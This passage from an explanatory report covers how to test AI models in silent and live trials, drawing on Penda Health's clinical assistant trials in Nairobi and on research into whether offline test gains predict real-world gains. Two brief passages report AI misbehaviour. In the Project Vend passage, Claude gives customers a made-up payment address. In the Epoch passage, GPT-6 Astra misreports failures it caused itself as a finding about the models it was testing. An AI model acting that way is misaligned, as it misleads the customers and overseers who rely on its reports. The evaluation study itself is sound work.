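n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.2, 300 requests are worth only about 107, and the limit rises to 2.8%.

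The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, the limit doubles to 2%. They also have to agree on what counts as serious, and an early audit at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics shows why this matters. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases from the first version of its assistant and found no unsafe advice in the 99 with enough documentation to judge. By the rule of three, this suggests a rate below about 3%. Yet the Kenyan panel that later reviewed visits with the button-operated tool found harmful advice in 7.8% of them. If the true rate by the quality team's standards were also 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about one in 3,000. The two groups probably had different ideas of what was harmful, although the cases or the tool may also have changed.

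### From hidden output to limited use

A silent trial can't show how staff respond to the assistant, because they don't see its advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that a silent trial can suggest a tool might help with workflow but can't directly establish that it reduces workload or reporting time. In live use, staff might ignore good advice, accept bad advice or spend longer on each case.

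The shop can start by letting a few employees use the assistant while someone watches. The observer might notice that an employee reads the recommendation only after telling Davis what she will get, which the log wouldn't record.

Next, the shop can send a small share of requests to the assistant and keep the old process ready in case it needs to switch back, which engineers call a rollback. If the shop receives 1,000 requests a week, a 5% share takes six weeks to produce 300 cases. Raising the share to 20% after two good days would expose far more customers while the shop still knew very little. A rollback can't recover money already paid out, so an employee should approve any action that is hard to reverse during the trial.

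A company with several branches can introduce the assistant in stages. If it has six branches, it might start two each month, in random order. It can compare each branch with its own earlier results and with the branches still waiting. It needs both comparisons because a branch that starts in January will have more returns than it had in November, whether or not the assistant helps.

Once the assistant influences decisions, its apparent accuracy becomes harder to interpret. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) warns that frequent agreement between a model and its users may be a sign that the users rely on it too much. One of the studies that El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues reviewed in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) demonstrated that successful advice can also look wrong afterwards. If the assistant predicts that Davis will complain and an employee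 prevents this by calling her, the records will show a prediction that didn't come true.

### Randomising by customer, employee or branch

The best way to find out whether the assistant improves results is to decide at random who uses it. The shop can randomise by customer, employee or branch. The last column below applies the formula above to a trial with 2,000 requests, assuming ρ is 0.02 among requests handled by the same employee or branch.

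| Randomise by | When to choose it | Independent cases that 2,000 requests are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Employees can switch the assistant on and off without carrying over what they learn | About 2,000 |
| Employee (40, with 50 requests each) | Employees learn from the assistant but mostly work alone | About 1,010 |
| Branch (4, with 500 requests each) | Employees share cases, advice or procedures | About 180 |

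With only four branches, one unusually good manager could also explain the whole difference. A company with few branches should usually randomise by employee within each branch and accept some contact between the groups.

That contact usually makes the assistant look less useful than it is. Suppose the assistant lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points, but employees without it get a quarter of that benefit by copying their colleagues. The trial will then measure a difference of only 3 points and need about 1.8 times as many cases to detect it. Contact can also exaggerate the benefit. If employees with the assistant work faster and take the easy requests from a shared queue, their colleagues will get more of the hard ones.

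### The Penda Health rollout

Penda combined a silent trial with a live one when it introduced the second version of its assistant, AI Consult. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 Nairobi clinics, could see the assistant's advice. Korom and colleagues, who work mainly at Penda and OpenAI, describe the study in unusual detail. OpenAI funded the study and made the model, GPT-4o.

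Clinicians had used the first version, with its button, in only about 60% of visits. The second ran whenever a clinician finished a section of the patient's notes. It displayed a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones, or a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Fifty-seven clinicians had this version. For the other 49, the software checked the notes in the same way but displayed nothing, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received.

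Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", in which the assistant's final check of at least one section still flagged a serious problem. In the first weeks, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. It needed the silent group as a baseline to show that clinicians were mostly not acting on the alerts.

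The log didn't show why, so Penda staff followed clinicians at every clinic. They found that the assistant often responded too slowly to be useful. Testing before launch had missed this because the delay grew with the number of simultaneous requests. Engineers rewrote the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds. Some clinicians also usually wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, so the advice arrived too late. Penda coached them to write as they worked.

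In March, Penda began a drive to increase adoption. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and clinicians met to discuss cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told each clinician her left-in-red rate and how it compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among the others. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

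To measure errors, 108 doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. The table gives the relative reduction in errors compared with the silent group.

| Type of error | 30 January to 28 February | 1 March to 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
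| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49% in the second period. The assistant's benefit in that period is well supported because Penda had assigned clinicians at random. There is less evidence that the adoption drive caused the improvement between the periods, because Penda had also made the software faster and revised its instructions, and all the clinicians with the assistant received these changes at about the same time.

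The doctors also judged only the written notes. Clinicians with the assistant wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may have been in what they wrote down. Their median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

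The two groups add up to 39,579 visits, slightly fewer than the paper's headline figure of 39,849.

### A later trial at the same clinics

The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which could have shown a larger benefit for patients, began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, where 52 clinicians used AI Consult and 51 worked without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis.

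Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered partly because patients were unevenly distributed. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 saw a clinician with the assistant and 401 saw one without it.

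Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the assistant. These ratings are compatible with the lack of a clear effect on patients. Reviewers had found treatment errors in about half of the visits during the rollout, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most such errors probably had no effect that a two-week follow-up could detect. Agweyu and colleagues had also planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect a modest improvement reliably.

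Two other features may have reduced the measured benefit. Clinicians in the trial received no extra encouragement to use the advice, whereas the rollout had needed a determined effort to get them to use it. The groups also worked in the same buildings, and during the rollout one clinician had already described "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Because the trial started so soon after the rollout, some clinicians in the group without the assistant had probably used it for the previous 11 weeks and kept what they had learned. A company that plans a randomised trial should therefore avoid giving the assistant to its future comparison group before the trial.

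### Predicting which answers users will reject

Live use also produces feedback from users, which a silent trial can't. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in a hospital's patient-records system that let staff click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer. The researchers used this feedback to predict which answers staff would reject.

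Users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%), and 878 of those were suitable for the analysis. Nurses rated answers much more often than trainee doctors, who used the assistant frequently, so the ratings represented some groups poorly.

Unell and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the early ratings and tested it on the following 4.5 months. Each week, they predicted the new ratings, then added the actual ratings to the training data. The model's inputs were the question, the user's job and department, and which language model would answer, but not the answer. Its AUC was 0.719, compared with about 0.62 using the question alone. Users' jobs and departments therefore help predict what they will reject, which a test with identical simulated users would miss.

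The predictions were still weak for individual questions. The model was right about 65% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting a thumbs-up. Unell and colleagues could adjust it to catch 99% of rejections, but flagging every question would catch all of them. The shop might use such predictions to choose which answers to review first. It shouldn't treat them as predictions of errors, because an employee may reject a correct answer that is too long or accept a wrong one that sounds plausible.

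### Consent, harm and cost

Silent trials still need privacy safeguards because the assistant reads real customers' records, even though its output is hidden. Bramley and colleagues anonymised their data and ran their trial as a service evaluation, which did not need formal ethical approval. In the United States, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) says that silent studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but that the ethics board must also decide whether the system is a medical device.

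The study of Penda's rollout relied on the general consent form that patients sign, which covered about 78% of eligible visits. The later trial told patients that AI would assist the clinician and asked for separate written consent, and only about 3% of eligible patients declined. The shop should at least find out whether its privacy notice allows the trial, remove details that the assistant doesn't need, and limit who can read the log.

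Silent trials can also raise an ethical problem when the hidden output is right. During Penda's rollout, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit to a clinician in the silent group. The assistant had produced several red alerts, hidden from the clinician, that recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues say the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

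An organisation can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which of the system's outputs someone must pass on during a silent trial. The rule has to be narrow, because about 40% of visits in the silent group ended with a red alert, and passing on every alert would have ended the silent trial. Davis's shop could have a safety employee read only those outputs that mention an injury or a dangerous product.

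Live trials need someone with the authority to stop them. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The investigators found no serious harm caused by the assistant but caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Running the model is usually a small part of the cost. In the same trial, it cost $0.04 per patient, less than the estimated $0.15 saved on antibiotics, although this comparison excludes the costs of building and maintaining the system. Reviewers are more expensive. If two people each review 300 of the shop's requests, at ten minutes per request, they spend 100 hours in total.

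### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for testing some high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market. These systems include ones that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary refund assistant isn't normally in this category, but privacy and consumer law still apply to it.

Under Article 60 of the Act, the company developing the system must submit a testing plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test is automatically approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must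 report serious incidents. The article has no general exemption for silent trials.

Under the 2024 text, these rules apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so a company planning a test should check both the original and amended dates.

### From clinics to offices

Davis's shop could adopt much of this practice with few changes. It can freeze the assistant, log its delays and missing data, watch employees use it, and keep a silent comparison group as Penda did.

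Conversations are harder to test silently. The models for kidney scans and lung tumours receive an image and return a score, so a silent trial can cover their whole task. A refund assistant may need to ask Davis which bottle she bought, but in a silent trial, as with a stored conversation, it receives only her replies to someone else. It also isn't allowed to issue a refund, so it can't see how the shop's software would respond. A silent trial can therefore test the assistant's advice on a documented case better than its ability to handle a request from start to finish.

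Hospitals also tend to have better evidence about who was right. A later operation or laboratory test can confirm a diagnosis, but nothing similar can show whether a dripping lid is a minor defect, so the shop will depend more on its reviewers.

Live trials are easier in many offices than in clinics. A wrong refund of $54.04 does much less harm than a missed heart condition, and the shop can often correct a wrongly refused refund with an apology and a payment. The shop can therefore start live use after a shorter silent trial than a clinic, as long as the assistant handles only small refunds and customers can easily reach a person.

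## Whether gains in testing predict gains at work

A live trial takes weeks, and Mei Davis's shop may want to change its assistant every few days. Launching changes based on test scores alone would save time, but whether the scores are enough depends on two separate questions. To choose a supplier, the shop needs to know whether tests rank different systems in the same order as real work does. Before it rewords an instruction or adjusts the search, it needs to know whether a gain in the test score predicts a gain in use. A test can be good at ranking suppliers and still be useless for small changes, because the differences between competing models are often much larger than the effect of rewording one instruction.

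### Rankings on tests and on real tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared models both on tests and on real work. Its Capabilities Index combines many public tests into one scale. In October 2026, Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result by the share it met of the requirements for an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%.

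A month later, Hong (2026) reported on their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two new models were roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on Epoch's work. None of the six models compared met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, OpenAI's model had improved on the index but not on Epoch's work, while Anthropic's had improved on both.

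The 17-point gap is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 32 points. Fable 5.2 is probably better at this kind of work, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

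Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Tests built from professional tasks can also produce a different ranking from Epoch's. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, which has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues call it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). A company should therefore give more weight to results on work like its own than to an overall ranking.

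Success can vary just as much within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how its own staff use AI agents, estimates that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. At those rates, agents would succeed about 68% of the time for a team whose tasks were 80% training-run checks and 20% inference code, and about 36% of the time for a team with the opposite mix. These rates may be higher than for research work in general, since staff can choose which tasks to hand over.

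A good ranking also doesn't show that the best system is good enough. Hong and colleagues count a result that meets 65% of the requirements as a failure, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only about 14% of the time.

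The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. That is rapid progress, but a client who handed over whole projects would still have to reject most of the results.

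### A simulated shop and a real one

For shops, the closest thing to a direct comparison is between Vending-Bench and Project Vend. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices, and is scored on how much money it makes. In Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small real shop for employees. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes some of what went wrong. Claude sometimes gave customers a made-up address for payments, so the money never arrived. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects without checking what they cost, and lost money.

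The simulated and real shops involve similar decisions, but their profits aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's employees could chat with the real shopkeeper and ask for strange products, while a simulation includes such requests only if its designers thought of them. An invented payment address loses no money in a simulation that credits every sale automatically. Results from one model running one shop also can't show whether the simulation ranks models correctly. That would take several models in both settings, preferably with several runs each. The real shop is more useful for finding faults to add to the simulation.

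### Linking test gains to live gains

For a company that already has an assistant, the second question is more pressing. Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, sets out a way to answer it in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, borrowing the idea of trial-level surrogacy from medicine. Medical researchers sometimes use a quick measurement, such as a blood marker, in place of a slow outcome, such as survival. Patients with a better marker may live longer, yet a drug that improves the marker may not lengthen anyone's life. To find out whether the marker can replace the outcome, researchers compare a drug's effect on each across many trials.

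A company can treat each past change to the assistant as a trial. For each one, it needs to measure how much the change raised the test score and how much it improved results with real customers. Even if customers who receive highly rated replies are less likely to complain, a change that raises ratings may not improve those results. For example, a new instruction might earn higher ratings by making every reply longer, but customers might stop reading before they reach the part they need.

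Schultzberg illustrates the method with an invented support assistant. The test measures the share of the assistant's replies that resolve a customer's problem correctly under the company's policy. The live outcome is the share of customers whose problem is resolved without a handover to an employee or another contact within seven days. In the example, R², the squared correlation between the true test effects and the true live effects, is 0.6. R² is 1 if test gains predict live gains perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

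The company can't observe true effects, only estimates with random error, and this makes the link look weaker:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of the test × reliability of the live trials

Reliability here is the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the variance of the error. In the example, true test effects have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points), and each estimate has an error variance of 1, so the test's reliability is 4 / 5 = 0.8. True live effects have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and the standard error of each live trial is also 0.3, so the reliability of the live trials is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The observed R² is therefore

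0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A company that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful test. It can correct the figure by subtracting the known error variances before calculating the correlation, but the result is still rough. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, with 200 past changes and a true R² of 0.5, the corrected estimate had a typical error of 0.17.

### The gain needed to skip a live trial

Once the company knows how test gains relate to gains at work, it can ship changes with a large enough test gain, stop those with a large enough loss, and send the rest to a live trial. The cutoffs depend on how much risk it accepts. For example, it might accept at most a 5% chance that a change it ships has no benefit or does harm.

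The average past change in the example raised the test score by 0.5 points and the live outcome by 0.05. The covariance between the true effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465. Dividing this by the variance of the measured test effects, 4 + 1 = 5, gives 0.093, so the forecast is

expected live effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (test gain − 0.5)

Each extra point on the test therefore predicts less than a tenth of a point with customers. The forecast also has an error, with a variance of 0.09 − 0.465² / 5 ≈ 0.0468 and hence a standard deviation of 0.216. For the risk to be 5%, the expected live effect has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.356 points. The necessary test gain is

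0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 3.8 points

The same method lets the company reject a change that lowers the test score by about 3.9 points or more. A change that raises the score by 2 points, which many teams would consider a good result, still has about a 19% chance of not helping customers.

The table gives results for weaker and stronger links at the same 5% risk. The last column follows from Schultzberg's figures for the changes shipped and stopped.

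| True R² | Test gain needed to ship | Changes shipped | Changes stopped | Changes that need a live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.8 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

Even an excellent test would replace fewer than a third of the live trials. If a company accepts a 10% risk, the threshold for an R² of 0.6 falls to 2.9 points and the share of changes shipped rises to 14%. Halving the test's standard error at the same risk lowers the threshold to about 2.4 points.

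These calculations assume the company knows the true link. When Schultzberg estimated the link from 100 simulated past changes and aimed for a 5% risk, the rule was usually cautious, but in 20% of simulations more than 5% of the shipped changes failed to help. With 400 past changes, that happened in 6% of simulations.

### What past experiments have found

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The fitted rule required a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed a live test.

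The result covers enough changes to be good evidence that gains in testing were only weakly linked to live gains in this case. By a rough calculation, the true R² is below about 0.1. But a clear headline may give readers less reason to click, so the test and the live outcome measured different things. A test of whether refunds follow the shop's policy might predict customer complaints much better than the headline test predicted clicks.

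Programming tools are a closer parallel to workplace assistants. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft developed a model that suggests edits as programmers type. The developers compared five offline benchmarks with full live experiments on 20 versions of the model, in two phases of development. None of the associations they report was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

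The most promising measure was an offline ratio of accepted to rejected suggestions. Real users dismissed fewer suggestions from versions with a higher ratio. The rank correlation was −0.71 in the first phase (95% interval −0.95 to −0.09) and −0.45 in the second (−0.92 to 0.34), but these intervals are very wide. Another benchmark's score rose with the number of suggestions users accepted, but it rose more consistently with the number they dismissed. Models may have scored higher on it partly because they made more suggestions.

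Ten experiments are too few to reliably detect even a useful link. In Schultzberg's example, the true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24, a correlation of 0.49. A company with ten past changes would have only about a 30% chance of finding that correlation statistically significant, even if it made just one comparison. It would need about 30 changes for an 80% chance. The Copilot result is therefore weak evidence for or against a link. The Upworthy result is stronger evidence against a link because it rests on 183 changes.

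The Copilot experiments also show how much the surrounding software can matter. When the developers tried the final model without other changes, users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions than before. With the same model and four changes to how the editor handled suggestions, users dismissed 10.1% fewer than before, although this decrease was not significant after correction. An offline score for the model alone could not have predicted both results.

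The most encouraging evidence comes from Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, used stored conversations to forecast how changes to a chat assistant would affect user engagement. A model rated each new reply by how likely the user was to come back within six hours. A formula then combined the average rating with three other facts known before launch, such as whether the new version used a model from a higher or lower capability tier. The researchers applied the formula unchanged to eight later experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between a new version and the existing one.

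The formula predicted a clear gain or loss in 75 comparisons, and 58 of these predictions matched one of the 68 statistically significant live results. It never predicted a gain where there was a significant loss, or the reverse. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of significant results it predicted, was 81.1%. The rating alone had an F1 score of 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

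Much of that success came from knowing the capability tier. When the two versions used models from different tiers, the formula scored 97.1% and the rating alone scored 3.0%. When the tiers matched, as they would for most changes to instructions or search settings, the formula scored 66.7% and the rating alone 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula is still useful for deciding which changes to try first, as Li and colleagues recommend, but they base launch decisions on live experiments.

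Engagement is also a poor goal for a refund desk. A user who returns to a chat assistant within six hours may have enjoyed it, but if Davis returns to the shop's assistant that soon, it probably hasn't solved her problem.

### How a judge can reverse a gain

An LLM judge can add a systematic error that, unlike the random errors described so far, does not shrink as a test grows. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions of an assistant, it only understates the gain, like the grader that turned a 30-point gap into 25.5 points. If it is less accurate on one version, it can make a real gain look like a loss.

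In Schultzberg's example, the true share of acceptable replies rises from 63% in the old version to 65% in the new one. The judge passes 5% of each version's unacceptable replies. It passes 90% of the old version's acceptable replies, and the table compares two possible rates for the new version.

| | Old version | New version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 |
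| Passed, if the judge recognises 90% of the new version's good replies | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 |
| Passed, if the judge recognises 87% of them | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |

A difference of three points in the judge's accuracy is enough to reverse the result. This could easily happen if the new version writes in a different style, since language models tend to favour their own text. Adding more test cases would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

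To fix this, the company can have people grade replies from both versions and measure the judge's accuracy on each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy between 90% and 87%, people would have to identify about 1,800 good replies from each version. A smaller sample can still expose a larger bias. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, the measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

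### Random audits

If a company lets changes with large gains in testing skip the live trial, it stops collecting the evidence that would show whether this rule works. It still measures live results for changes with middling test scores, but not for the ones it ships directly. Its developers also have a reason to look for changes that get high scores from the judge, whether or not they help customers.

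Schultzberg simulated this problem with 150 proposed changes per round and a rule meant to keep the risk below 10%. From the seventh round on, the more a change raised the true test score beyond 2 points, the worse its expected live effect. Without audits, the company kept shipping about 19 changes a round, and 31% of them failed to help or did harm. Statistical monitoring of the changes that still had live trials detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

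An audit experiment is a live trial of a change that the rule would have shipped without a trial. The company launches the change but keeps a small, randomly chosen share of customers on the old version for comparison. It must randomly choose which changes to audit, because developers might pick the ones they trust most. When Schultzberg simulated auditing a random 40% of shipped changes, monitoring detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within three or four rounds.

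A company that ships few changes should audit a larger share of them. If Davis's shop proposes 40 changes a year and ships 7% of them on test results alone, it ships about three that way. A 40% audit would cover roughly one, so the shop might as well audit all three.

### Whether the next change resembles past ones

The method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. There is good reason to doubt it, because a company's records may mix reworded instructions, new search settings and replacements of the whole model, and the relationship between test gains and live gains may differ for each.

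Mixing different kinds of change can make test gains seem to predict live gains when they don't. Suppose that rewording instructions tends to lower both the test score and the live outcome slightly, while replacing the model tends to raise both. Suppose also that, within each kind of change, the size of the test gain doesn't predict the size of the live gain. Plotted together, the two groups still form a rising line, and in one of Schultzberg's calculations their combined R² is 0.81. The company would learn only that new models tend to help more than new wording, and would be wrong to use the line to choose between two new wordings. According to Schultzberg, the extreme case of this mistake is using comparisons of whole models to judge small changes.

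In the experiments at Meta, for example, the rating alone predicted results much less accurately in later comparisons than in earlier ones. On 286 earlier comparisons, it had an F1 score of 75.8% and was wrong about the direction eight times. On 113 later ones, its F1 score fell to 34.3% and it was wrong about the direction 31 times, always for versions that used models from different tiers. The full formula's F1 score fell only from 82.9% to 81.1% because it took the tier into account.

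A company can test the assumption in the same way, by fixing its rule and checking the forecasts against later live trials. It should also define the kinds of change before it looks at the results, then compare the link between test gains and gains at work within each kind. Neither check guarantees that the link will hold for a new kind of change. If Davis's shop has only ever reworded instructions, it has no basis for shipping its first change of model on test results alone. Changes of the same kind can also differ in ways the company hasn't recognised. When Schultzberg drew one in five simulated changes from an unrecognised group with a weaker link, 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a target of 10%.

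### A first rollout

A company launching its first assistant has no past changes from which to estimate how gains in testing relate to gains at work, so it can't calculate a test score that would justify skipping a live trial. Another company's records would be a poor substitute. Even records of the company's own later changes wouldn't fully apply to a launch, because adding an assistant to a refund desk is a different kind of change from adjusting one already there.

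Tests can still help the shop reject versions with obvious faults and choose which version to try. The Copilot developers, for example, had a set of 19 cases that every version was supposed to handle. Scores on these cases had little relation to overall live results, but the developers found the set useful for catching known failures before users saw them.

The shop should also start recording the kind of each change, along with its test gain and live effect and their standard errors. It should run live trials on some safe changes with poor test scores too. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a company had recorded only changes with above-average test results, and the usual correction for noise gave an R² of 1 when the true figure was 0.6.

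How soon these records become useful depends on how many requests the shop handles and how large the effects of its changes are. If 70% of customers normally get their problem resolved, a live trial needs about 47,000 customers in each group to reach the standard error of 0.3 points in Schultzberg's example. If Davis's shop divides its 40,000 requests a year among ten trials, each will have a standard error of about 1.4 points. If live effects are as small as those in the example, a true R² of 0.6 would then appear as 0.02, and the shop would need about 400 trials, or 40 years, for an 80% chance of detecting the link between test gains and live gains.

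A new assistant may have larger faults to fix, however. If the true live effects had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 0.3, the shop could detect the link with about 23 trials, which would take a little over two years. It would then know that the test has some value, but it would still need many more trials to set a reliable threshold for when to skip a trial.
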